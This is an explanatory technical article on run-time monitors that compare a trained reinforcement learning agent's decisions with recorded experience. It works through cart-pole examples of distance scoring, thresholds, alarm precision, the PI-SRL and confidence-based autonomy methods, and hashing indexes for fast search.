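# Run-time monitoring of reinforcement learning agents against recorded experience

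## Trained agents, recorded experience and run-time monitors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, list robot hands, stratospheric balloons and the control of blood glucose among its uses. Engineers normally train an agent in a simulator or another controlled setting, stop its learning, and then deploy it. Conditions will eventually differ from those in training, for example because a sensor drifts or a brake wears down. A run-time monitor is a separate program that compares each decision the agent makes during operation with a record of earlier experience and raises an alarm when the match is poor. It does not change how the agent makes decisions.

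### A cart that balances a pole

The usual teaching example is a cart on a straight track with a pole attached to its top by a free joint. The agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The rules are in *Cart Pole*, a page from the manual for Gymnasium, a software library of such practice tasks.

The state is the description of the situation that the agent receives at each step. Here it consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. The action is the agent's choice to push the cart left or right with a fixed force. After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, which for the cart is +1 for every step. An episode is one complete run. It starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends when the pole tilts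 more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The highest possible total reward is therefore 500.

A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. A value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state onward if it keeps to its policy. For an agent that always lasts the full 500 steps, the value of the starting state is 500. If the pole is at 11.9 degrees and falling, the value is 1 or 2. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total from step *t* (the return) becomes

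$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With γ = 0.99, the return for a full run of the cart is about 99. The action-value function *Q(s, a)* is the expected return when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Some agents have no separate policy. They learn *Q* and take the action with the highest value.

### Why a network outputs an action in any state

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. For the cart, the network takes four numbers as input and outputs one number for each of the two possible pushes, and the program chooses the push with the higher number. The network uses only multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions, which produce a result for any four numbers. No step checks whether training included a similar state. Training adjusted the network's weights to produce good outputs in the states the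 agent visited. In other states, the network extrapolates using the same weights, and the resulting push may be sensible or disastrous.

The network's apparent confidence does not help identify unfamiliar states. In the simplest possible policy, the difference between the two outputs is proportional to the state. The standard conversion into probabilities turns a difference of 1 into a 73% probability for the preferred push. A state ten times further out in the same direction gives a difference of 10, which raises the probability to 99.995%. The value function is usually a network too, and it also extrapolates in unfamiliar states. Haider and colleagues call this failing silently.

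A good training score is no evidence about such states either, because it averages over the episodes the agent went through, and states it never entered don't affect it. A cart agent that scores 500 every time starts with the pole almost upright and mostly keeps it there. Two agents with this perfect score could push in opposite directions when the pole is tilted 10 degrees and the cart is moving fast towards the end of the track.

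Haider and colleagues measured how changes to the environment affected a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a goal. In the environment it had trained in, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box from more than 10 centimetres. The researchers then froze the policy and doubled the box's size in each dimension. The arm succeeded in only 14 of 100 episodes and dropped the box from more than 10 centimetres in 52. When they replaced the box with a ball, the arm succeeded in 56.

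A state can be new to an agent because the world has changed, but the same study lists two other causes. The agent may have explored only a small part of an unchanged environment, or its network may have learned poorly from what the agent encountered, or forgotten it.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor first needs a record of experience. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) write one item of experience as $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t)$, meaning a state, the action taken there, the next state and the reward. A monitor can keep the items themselves, a summary such as their average and spread, or a second network trained on them.

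Which states count as familiar depends heavily on when the experience was recorded. Haider and colleagues ignored the training history and recorded 100 new episodes with the finished policy. For the cart, a record of all of training would include the clumsy early attempts and hundreds of falls, whereas a record of the finished agent would include hardly any. A pole at 11 degrees would therefore be familiar under the training record but unfamiliar under the finished agent's record.

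The matching rule determines how alike two cases are. The strictest rule is exact identity. Haider and colleagues note that it is appealing for safety, since the agent's behaviour in a known case is already on record, but that it permits no generalisation. With four real-valued numbers per state, practically every live state of the cart would count as new. Monitors therefore work with degrees of likeness, and the choice of measure affects which states count as similar. A plain distance treats differences of 0.1 in position and 0.1 radians in angle as equal, although 0.1 units is about 4% of the way from the centre to the end of the track and 0.1 radians is nearly half the way from upright to a fall. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD), the field's term for data unlike those of training, has no meaning until someone has fixed such a rule. Haider and colleagues consider seven candidates, including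 the distance between single states, the distance between whole trajectories and the error of a learned model of the environment, but do not single out any of them as the right one.

The rule produces a score. In Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for testing monitors, this is the whole formal definition of a detector: it learns from normal trajectories and then returns one number per step, where a larger number means stronger evidence that something is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers seldom have abnormal data in advance, so they set the threshold from the scores of normal runs, and they do it in quite different ways:

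- Sedlmeier and colleagues take the average score on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary decisions lie above that line.
- Haider and colleagues take the 99th percentile of separate normal episodes. About 1% of ordinary decisions then raise an alarm, which over a 500-step episode adds up to five.
- For one of its detectors, Mittag and colleagues' benchmark takes the highest score in a set of normal data that the detector did not learn from. Few ordinary decisions will exceed it, and neither will the milder faults.

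The last part is the fallback, which takes over after an alarm. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest handing control to a more conservative policy or a human. Haider and colleagues stop the robot's motors. Stopping wouldn't work for the cart, because both of its actions are pushes and the pole would fall if the cart were idle, so its fallback would have to be a second controller. Testing whether switching to the fallback prevents harm requires separate experiments.

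Müller and colleagues point out that a monitor in a real deployment often cannot watch for drops in reward, because computing the reward would require someone to supervise the agent or install extra measuring equipment. They also warn that a manufacturer may keep the policy network closed, which leaves a monitor with only states, actions and next states.

### Unfamiliar states, unsupported actions, unexpected outcomes

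A live decision can fail to match the record in its state, in its action or in what follows.

An unfamiliar state has no close match in the record. If somebody knocks the pole and it swings faster than it did in any recorded episode, the state is unfamiliar no matter what the agent does next.

An action is unsupported when the record contains many cases of the current state but few or none in which that action was taken. Suppose the record holds thousands of cases in which the pole leans slightly to the right, nearly all of them show a push to the right, and the agent now pushes left. Sedlmeier and colleagues classify a combination of state and action as OOD if it did not occur in training. An agent with a frozen, deterministic policy will seldom take an unsupported action if the record is of its own behaviour, since the same state always leads to the same push. Unsupported actions matter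 more when the record comes from somebody else (human drivers, for instance), when the policy chooses partly at random, or when engineers have retrained the agent since the record was made.

An unexpected outcome is a next state that differs from those that previously followed similar states and actions. For example, the pole leans right and the agent pushes right as it always has, but the pole keeps falling because the motor has lost half its force. Records normally contain the command the agent issued, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) make explicit in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, but a broken motor may do something else. The fault therefore appears as an unexpected outcome, not an unsupported action.

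A monitor can score the state and the proposed action before the agent acts, so it could in principle block the action, but it can score the outcome only after the next state arrives. If a car has lost braking power, an example from Müller and colleagues, the first evidence is a braking manoeuvre that has already gone wrong.

A monitor that checks only one part of the decision misses faults that appear elsewhere. Mittag and colleagues describe an agent that reaches unfamiliar states where every step remains predictable. This happens when a cart is 1.5 units from the centre. The pole obeys the same physics there, so a check on outcomes detects nothing unusual. The opposite case occurs in Haider and colleagues' tests, where one box is twenty times heavier than in training. The arm's state contains positions and movements but no weights, so the states look ordinary until the gripper begins to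 lift.

What a monitor can detect depends mainly on its inputs and less on its formula. The simplest detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark measures the distance from an average, and can take as input states alone, states with actions, or whole transitions including the next state.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Müller and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that every anomaly is dangerous. A state is unfamiliar if it differs from the recorded experience, but whether it is dangerous depends on what the policy does next. The cart can illustrate familiar and unfamiliar states, each of which may be safe or dangerous.

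| | The policy copes | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | The pole is within a degree of upright and the cart is near the centre. The record holds thousands of such cases, and nearly all of those episodes reached 500 steps. | The pole is upright but the cart is drifting towards the right-hand end of the track. The agent never learned to turn back, and all of several hundred recorded cases ended off the track. |
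| **Unfamiliar state** | The cart stands still 1.5 units left of the centre with the pole upright. No recorded episode went there, but the policy balances the pole as usual. | Somebody knocks the pole, which swings faster than in any recorded case. The policy pushes the wrong way. |

A monitor that measures only similarity to recorded experience raises alarms in the bottom row, but an operator wants alarms in the right-hand column. The monitor does what the operator wants in two of the cases, raising an alarm for the knocked pole and none in the ordinary case.

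Harmless unfamiliar states are common. When Haider and colleagues placed the box near the edges of the table, where it had never started in training, the arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. They stress that an unfamiliar state does not imply a harmful decision without further assumptions.

A familiar state in which the agent always fails is the more worrying case, because a likeness monitor raises no alarm when the state closely matches its record. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explicitly identify such regions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers. These regions lie within what the model covers, but the model errs there because it learned too little or learned the wrong thing. A monitor can detect them if its record also includes how each episode ended, so that it raises an alarm when the closest matches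 ended badly. That requires recorded failures, which a hundred good episodes from a fully trained agent are unlikely to provide.

### Counting errors

Whether an alarm is correct depends on the condition the monitor is meant to detect. An alarm raised when the cart is 1.5 units off centre is correct if the condition is "unfamiliar state" and false if it is "the policy is about to fail". A monitor can err by raising an alarm when the condition is absent (a false alarm) or by raising none when it is present (a missed case).

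Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are abnormal. The monitor catches 90% of the abnormal decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 normal ones. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 495 false alarms, and misses 10 abnormal decisions.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all normal decisions | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |
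| Missed-case rate | missed cases ÷ all abnormal decisions | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Precision | true alarms ÷ all alarms | 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.26 |

Recall is the share of abnormal decisions that the monitor catches, which is 90% here. F1 combines recall and precision into one score that is low if either is low.

A monitor with error rates of 5% and 10% sounds respectable, yet about 85 of every 100 alarms are false. The reason is the base rate, the share *p* of decisions that are abnormal in the first place. With recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*,

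$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

If only one decision in a thousand is abnormal, the same monitor's precision falls below 2%. At the original base rate of 1%, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Müller and colleagues report that with too many false alarms, people start ignoring the alerts and control keeps switching between policies.

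The formula also shows why precision measured in a laboratory test seldom holds in deployment. Test sets, including those of Haider and colleagues, often contain about as many abnormal steps as normal ones. On such a set, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 95%.

Unlike these four measures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because the base rate of abnormal cases does not affect it, but for the same reason it cannot predict how many alarms will be genuine.

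For the boxes near the table's edge, Haider and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for a detector that compares single states and 0.77 for one that predicts the next state. For the heavy box, the next-state detector scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.76. One would expect this pattern from the kinds of mismatch involved, though the heavy-box gap is too small to rely on. Even with AUROCs in the high 0.70s, either detector would have to flag more than 85% of the normal steps to catch 95% of the steps with the heavy box. Part of that poor result comes from the labels, since the researchers counted every step of a disturbed episode as abnormal, including those before the gripper had touched the box.

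## Matching a decision to stored cases by distance

The simplest monitor stores individual past cases, each a state and the action the agent took in it. At every step it measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored cases and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Statisticians call this nearest-neighbour matching. It requires no training, and an engineer can investigate an alarm by looking up the nearest cases. The results depend on the measure of distance, the scale of each variable, the number of neighbours and the threshold.

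### Five stored cases

This example omits the pole to keep the arithmetic short, so a state is just the cart's position in metres and its speed in metres per second. The record holds five cases.

| Case | Position | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 | right |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | right |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | right |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | left |
| E | 0.9 | 0.6 | left |

The distance between the current state (*x*, *v*) and a stored state is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the score is the average distance to the three nearest cases:

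$$d_i=\sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(v-v_i)^2},\qquad z=\frac{d_{(1)}+d_{(2)}+d_{(3)}}{3}$$

The threshold is 0.2.

Suppose the cart is at position 0.15 with speed 0.1. Case B is 0.05 away, and A and C are each 0.11 away. The score is 0.09, so the state is familiar. The monitor then checks the proposed action against these three cases. The agent pushed right in all of them, so the monitor accepts "right" and flags "left" as an unsupported action.

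Now suppose the cart is at 0.5 with speed 0.9. D and E are both 0.5 away and C is 0.81 away, which gives a score of 0.60, so the state is unfamiliar. The agent pushed left in two of these three cases, but they are too far away to be evidence for or against a push.

### Rescaling a variable

If a technician converts all stored and live speeds to feet per second but leaves positions in metres, every speed value grows by a factor of 3.28. For the cart at 0.15 metres, the distances to A and C rise from 0.11 to 0.33, and the score rises from 0.09 to 0.24. The monitor now raises a false alarm, although the cart is in the same ordinary state as before.

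Shrinking a variable's values can make the monitor miss unfamiliar states. For example, a cart at 0.15 metres moving at 0.9 metres per second is faster than any stored case. In the original units its score is 0.76, well above the threshold. With speeds in metres per tenth of a second, every speed value is ten times smaller, the score drops to 0.09, and the monitor passes "right" as a well-supported action. The state at 0.5 metres remains unfamiliar however small the speed values become, because its position is at least 0.3 metres from that of every stored case.

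A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the record, which makes the choice of units irrelevant. The designers then have to choose a new threshold. In the example, the familiar state would score 0.35 and the unfamiliar one 2.29, so the old threshold of 0.2 would flag both. Scaling this way also gives great weight to any variable that hardly changed during recording, so a little sensor noise in that variable can trigger alarms.

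The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the spread of each variable and also for the way variables move together. Mittag and colleagues include it in their benchmark as

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where *x* is the current state, μ is the average of the record, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This formula measures the distance from the average, not from individual cases, so it works well only if the record forms a single, roughly elliptical cloud. The five cart cases form two groups. Their average is position 0.42 and speed 0.28, in the gap between the groups, where the cart has never been. The Mahalanobis score there is zero, the most familiar value possible, whereas the average distance to the three nearest cases is 0.35 and would raise an alarm.

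*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a training method for humanoid shop robots, deals with this by modelling the record as several clusters and measuring the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. But storing every case isn't necessarily better. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested scores based on the 1, 5 or 10 nearest cases, with two distance measures, and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable. That trial compared network summaries of camera images, so its result may not carry over to a state of four numbers. Mittag and colleagues' benchmark doesn't help here, because none of its eight detectors uses nearest neighbours.

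### How many neighbours

With three neighbours and a threshold of 0.2, the monitor raises an alarm even when the cart is in the same state as stored case D, because the record has only two cases in that region. The distance to D is zero and the distance to E is 0.14, but the third neighbour is 0.72 away, which brings the score to 0.29.

A rule that uses only the nearest case avoids this problem, but a single faulty sensor reading in the record is enough to make the rule treat all the states around it as familiar. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the influence of such errors, but the record has to be dense wherever normal operation takes the agent, including places it rarely visits.

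### PI-SRL: asking a teacher when no case is near

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) presents a complete learning method built around the nearest-case rule, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL). García and Fernández published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2012, before deep networks became the usual form of policy. PI-SRL is meant to let an agent explore without wrecking itself. It relies on a teacher, an existing controller that is safe but performs poorly.

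Each case in PI-SRL consists of a state, an action and an estimate of the state's value. The risk function uses only the nearest case:

$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s,s_i)<\theta\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the risk is 0 the state is "known", and the agent repeats the action from the nearest case. When the risk is 1 the state is "unknown", and the teacher chooses the action.

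The word "risk" is misleading here because García and Fernández's function measures only how unfamiliar a state is. Earlier researchers had defined risk as the probability that a run ends in an error state, such as a crash. An agent has to crash repeatedly to learn that probability, which García and Fernández wanted to avoid. They assume that every error state lies in the unknown region, so a known state that leads straight to a crash would have a risk of 0. They mention a mechanism for detecting such states as future work. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) instead estimates the risk of a new state from its similarity to states already known to be risky.

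PI-SRL builds its record in two stages, and in the first it copies the teacher. The record starts empty, so at first every state is unknown and the teacher makes every decision. PI-SRL stores each unknown state with the teacher's action. If a stored case is close enough to the current state, the agent acts on that case and PI-SRL adds nothing. When the record exceeds a maximum size, PI-SRL deletes the least-used cases. García and Fernández acknowledge that this can erase valuable experience of rare situations. A monitor would then raise alarms in those situations again.

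Simply storing everything the teacher did worked much worse. In a helicopter task, 100 episodes of the teacher's flights produced 600,000 cases, but an agent that copied the nearest one kept crashing. Small differences between its actions and the teacher's added up and took it to states that the teacher had never visited. PI-SRL hovered safely with a limit of 49,735 cases because it had recorded the teacher's response in states that the copying agent reached. A large record of one controller may therefore contain few of the states that another will enter.

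In the second stage the agent tries to improve on the teacher. In known states it adds a small random amount to the stored action, with standard deviation σ. In unknown states the teacher acts until the agent is back in known territory. PI-SRL updates the record only after episodes whose total reward comes close to the best so far, within a margin of 5%. It then adds the unknown states from that episode as new cases. It replaces the action in an existing case only if

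$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)>0$$

where *r* is the reward, *s'* is the next state and *V* is the estimated value. A positive δ means that the altered action turned out better than the stored value had predicted.

### Failure counts in four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. The size limit in the table is an estimate of how many cases it takes to copy the teacher.

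| Task | State variables | θ | Size limit | What counts as failure | Failures in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | Hitting a wall or obstacle | None with little noise; 78.8 on average in 500 trials at σ = 0.09 |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | Pole beyond 12 degrees or cart beyond 2.4 m | 243 in the high-noise runs of 12,000 trials |
| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | Crash | None in 5,000 episodes with low or medium noise; a low number with high noise |
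| Managing a company | 12 | 100 | 513 | Bankruptcy | None in 100 episodes with low or medium noise; a low number with high noise |

Avoiding failures lowered the total reward. In the helicopter task, where scores closer to zero are better, the total was about −180 million with medium noise and no crashes, compared with about −76 million with high noise and some crashes.

Failures in the pole task became rarer over time. Of the 243 failures, 126 occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000. At first, the known region extended almost to the angles and positions at which an episode fails, so a slightly altered push could end the run before the teacher could act. As the agent improved, its stored cases gathered around the upright, centred state, which left a wider margin between the known region and failure.

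PI-SRL had fewer failures than the two other learning methods that García and Fernández tested. One of these, the evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event of a 2009 competition, reached a slightly better total reward on that task. The comparisons are between complete algorithms, so PI-SRL's low failure counts reflect the teacher, the cautious updates and the small noise as well as the alarm. García and Fernández did not run the same exploring agent with the alarm switched off. The failure counts also don't show how often the teacher took over needlessly.

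The choice of θ needs similar caution. García and Fernández set it to the average distance between successive states in a run of the teacher. This measures how far the system moves in one step, which may differ from how far the agent can safely stray from its record. θ also depends on how the state is scaled. The simulated car moves half a metre per step, so with positions in metres θ would be at least 0.5. The reported value of 0.01 implies that they rescaled the state first. The value of 100 for the company suggests that they used amounts of money without rescaling, in which case the variables with the largest numbers would dominate the distance.

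### An alarm that comes too late

One of the parking experiments resembles a deployment in which conditions have changed. García and Fernández built the record with some random error in the steering, then tripled that error and set the exploration noise to zero. As before, the agent repeated its stored actions in known states and the teacher took over in unknown ones. The teacher had been safe under the original conditions, but now neither the stored actions nor the handover prevented repeated collisions.

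In García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the explanation for PI-SRL's remaining failures is that a yes-or-no alarm can come too late. If a helicopter is about to crash when it enters an unknown state, calling the teacher merely postpones the crash. They replaced the step with a smooth curve that gives the probability of following the teacher. If *d* is the distance to the nearest case, a curve that fits their description is

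$$\varrho(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\frac{k}{\theta}\left(d-\theta+\frac{\theta}{k}\right)}}$$

where *k* sets the steepness. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign in front of θ/*k*, which would make the teacher step in later, not earlier as they intend.) With their example values of θ = 0.3 and *k* = 6, the teacher takes about 5% of decisions at a distance of 0.1, 27% at 0.2 and 73% at 0.3.

They report that the revised method avoided all failures in the simulated helicopter and company tasks, with no loss in final performance. The revised method also starts with an empty record and relies on the teacher more in the early episodes, so the smooth curve may not fully explain the result. With a gentler curve, the method also calls the teacher more often in states the agent would have managed alone.

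### Confidence-based autonomy: unfamiliar or ambiguous

The nearest case can be close even when the nearby cases disagree on what to do. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe work dating back to the late 2000s that added a second check for this. Their agent learns from a human's demonstrations, not from rewards. It trains a classifier that assigns an action to each state and outputs a confidence in that choice. The agent acts alone only if the nearest demonstration is close enough and the confidence is high enough. Otherwise it pauses and requests a demonstration, which it adds to the record before retraining.

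The distance threshold is three times the average distance between each demonstration and its nearest neighbour. For the five cart cases, each nearest neighbour is 0.14 away, so the threshold would be 0.42. A cart at position 0.5 with speed 0.3 is 0.36 from both case B and case D. It passes the distance test, but the recorded push is to the right in B and to the left in D. Chernova and Veloso call such a state ambiguous. The earlier rule, with three neighbours and a threshold of 0.2, would flag the same state as unfamiliar.

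The distance test catches cases that confidence alone would miss. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, for example, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, far from any demonstration.

Chernova and Veloso set the confidence thresholds using held-out demonstrations that the classifier gets wrong. The threshold for each boundary between actions is the average confidence of the mistakes at that boundary, or 0 if there are none.

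They tested the method in a driving simulator. The agent's car travels at 60 miles per hour among slower traffic and can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All versions started with the same 300 demonstrations, and the totals include them.

| How the demonstrations were selected | Demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars after training |
|---|---|---|
| By the teacher, without feedback from the agent | 1,300 | 2.7% |
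| By the agent, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| By the agent, with a separate threshold per boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| By the teacher, only to correct mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| By the agent with separate thresholds, plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

In the third row, training ended because the agent had stopped requesting help, yet it still spent 1.9% of the test touching other cars, usually after merging too close to another vehicle. Neither check stopped it because its states were near enough to earlier demonstrations and its confidence was high. A human who watched and corrected the mistakes eliminated the collisions.

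The last two rows give a rough idea of the number of false alarms. The complete method used about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, and Chernova and Veloso attribute these to states in which the agent would have chosen correctly anyway. However, the requests reduced collisions during training from 278 with corrections alone to 188 with the complete method. These results come from one simulator and one teacher, who was also one of the researchers, and they don't separate the effects of the distance and confidence checks.

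An ambiguous state is not always dangerous. If an obstacle is straight ahead and both sides are clear, a human may go left one time and right another. Both choices are fine, but the conflicting demonstrations keep the agent's confidence low, so it continues to request help. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to store such choices as equally valid.

### When the agent no longer learns

PI-SRL and confidence-based autonomy both protect an agent while it is still learning. Chernova and Veloso suggested leaving their checks on after learning ends, to notify the user of system errors and unexpected inputs. They said this would take almost no computation but needed further study.

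An exploring agent enters unfamiliar states largely because its designers add noise to its actions, and they can reduce that noise if the agent fails too often. A fixed agent enters them because of faults, changed surroundings or rare events, which the designers cannot control in the same way.

In PI-SRL the stored cases are also the policy. In a known state, meaning one for which it has a stored action, the agent stays close to that action and so never takes an unsupported one. If the policy is a fixed neural network, a nearby case shows only that a similar state occurred before. The network may output something quite different from the stored action, so the cart monitor checks the action separately.

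During learning, the teacher's response to an alarm becomes a new case that the agent learns from, which helps prepare it for similar states. A fixed policy does not change after an alarm, so if the monitor stored every state that triggered one, the alarms would stop even though the agent was just as unprepared. The record therefore has to stay fixed too, or grow only with cases whose outcomes somebody has checked.

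False alarms are also more disruptive for a machine at work, because they can interrupt a job. In PI-SRL, a false alarm leads to one action from an automatic controller, and in the driving simulator it leads to a pause and a keystroke.

A monitor for a fixed agent therefore needs a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Neither PI-SRL's average step length nor Chernova and Veloso's factor of three provides one, but Haider and colleagues' percentile of normal scores does. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) similarly describes a threshold calibrated on successful runs. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* uses the spread of distances in the training data to define familiar, mildly unfamiliar and strongly unfamiliar zones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes separate scores for observations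 and actions, each with its own threshold, similar to Chernova and Veloso's two checks.

When designers set the threshold from stored cases, they must not compare a case with itself, since that distance is always zero and would make the threshold too low. They can use separate episodes or leave each case out in turn. The five-case cart record is too small for either method to give a useful result. Leaving out each case in turn gives scores between 0.33 and 0.63, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag all five. A threshold of 0.63, the highest score, would not flag the cart at position 0.5 with speed 0.9, which scored 0.60.

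## Searching a large experience record quickly

A monitor may need more time to search a record of a million cases than it has between two decisions. Suppose each case is a vector (a list) of 512 four-byte numbers, a plausible size for a network's summary of a camera image. The record then takes up about 2 GB, and a full scan reads all of it at every step. If memory delivers 20 GB per second, each scan takes about 0.1 seconds, but a car that receives 20 images a second has only 0.05 seconds for each one.

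A full scan is still the best choice for small records, because it never misses a neighbour. A million states of the cart, with four numbers each, take 16 MB, which the same computer reads in about a millisecond. Larger records need an index, a data structure built in advance that limits the search to a small part of the record.

### Why trees stop helping

A space-partitioning tree splits the record in half by one variable, for example at the median cart position, then splits each half by another variable, and so on. Twenty rounds of splitting divide a million cases into cells of about one case each. The search follows the splits to the live state's cell, measures the distance to the case there, and then visits only the other cells that could contain a closer case, which are few when the state has four variables.

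With 512 variables, the search can rule out almost no cases. Suppose the variables are independent and each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The nearest of a million cases is then about 28 away from a typical live state, and an average case about 32. Each split runs through the middle of one variable, so the live state is typically about 1 away from it. Even the cell on the wrong side of all 20 splits begins only about √20 ≈ 4.5 away. Every cell could contain a case closer than 28, so the search visits them all. Trees do better on real records, in which many variables move together, but this advantage shrinks as the number of independent variables grows.

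### Hash codes from random hyperplanes

Locality-sensitive hashing gives each case a short code, chosen so that similar cases often get the same one. The monitor stores the cases in a table by code and measures the live state's distance only to cases with the same code. A common version, SimHash, comes from a 2002 paper by Moses Charikar.

To make codes of *k* bits, a program draws *k* random vectors once and reuses them for every state. For each vector, it multiplies the state's numbers by the vector's corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each vector defines a hyperplane through the origin (a line if the state has two variables), and the bit records which side of it the state is on.

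The five cart cases from the previous section show how this works. The live cart is at position 0.15 with speed 0.1, and the three vectors are (1, −1), (−1, 3) and (2, 1).

| State | Position, speed | Code | Code after subtracting the record's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cart | 0.15, 0.1 | 111 | 000 |
| A | 0.1, 0.0 | 101 | 000 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1 | 111 | 000 |
| C | 0.1, 0.2 | 011 | 010 |
| D | 0.8, 0.5 | 111 | 111 |
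| E | 0.9, 0.6 | 111 | 111 |

In the third column, the live cart shares its code with the distant cases D and E but not with its neighbours A and C. The hyperplanes pass through the origin, so a state's code depends only on its direction from the origin, and D and E lie in almost the same direction as the live cart. Subtracting the record's average from every state moves the origin to the middle of the record. The live cart then shares its code with A and B, but still not with C.

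The chance that two vectors share a bit depends on the angle θ between them. Only the random vector's component in the plane of the two vectors affects their bits. The hyperplane meets that plane in a line through the origin, and every orientation of the line is equally likely. The line separates the two vectors if it falls within the angle between them, which has probability θ/π. The vectors therefore share the bit with probability 1 − θ/π, or 5/6 at 30°.

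All *k* bits must agree for two codes to match. At 30° and with 16 bits this has a probability of (5/6)¹⁶, or about 5%, so designers use several tables, each with its own random vectors, and collect the matches from all of them. With *L* tables, the probability of finding a case is

$$P=1-\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{k}\right]^{L}$$

| Angle between live state and stored case | 16 bits, 20 tables | 12 bits, 20 tables | 16 bits, 60 tables |
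|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 30° | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| 45° | 18% | 47% | 45% |
| 60° | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Distances to measure, for a million cases | about 300 | about 4,900 | about 900 |

The last row assumes that the cases are spread evenly over the codes. Computing the codes and the 300 distances then takes about 320,000 multiplications per decision, compared with 512 million for a full scan. Records of a trained agent are usually clustered, because the agent spends most of its time in similar states, so the common codes will have many more cases.

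### How index errors become alarm errors

If the index misses a neighbour, the state looks less familiar than it is. Suppose the tables return A, B and D for the live cart but miss C. The average distance to the three cases is then 0.31 instead of 0.09. This exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.2, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

These false alarms are most likely in situations that are normal but rare. If a state has thousands of close neighbours, the index can miss some and still find others. But if a state's only neighbour is 30° away, the index with 16 bits and 20 tables has a 33% chance of missing it. The program draws its random vectors only once, so a state whose only neighbour is missed will trigger the same false alarm on every visit.

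If the index misses some of a state's nearest neighbours, the distance score can only rise, provided the monitor measures the true distance to every case it retrieves. With a fixed threshold, these misses cause extra false alarms but no extra missed detections. However, if designers set the threshold from normal scores computed with the same index, its errors raise the threshold, and unfamiliar states may then pass.

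An index can cause the monitor to miss unfamiliar states if the monitor treats a shared code as a match without measuring the distance. A single case 60° away has a 3% chance of sharing a code with the live state in at least one of 20 tables. If the record holds 100 such cases and their chances are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one matches. The codes also ignore how far a state is from the origin, so a state ten times further out in the same direction gets the same code. A monitor that relied on codes alone would therefore accept a violent swing of the pole as familiar if the record held a gentle swing whose state values were in the same proportions.

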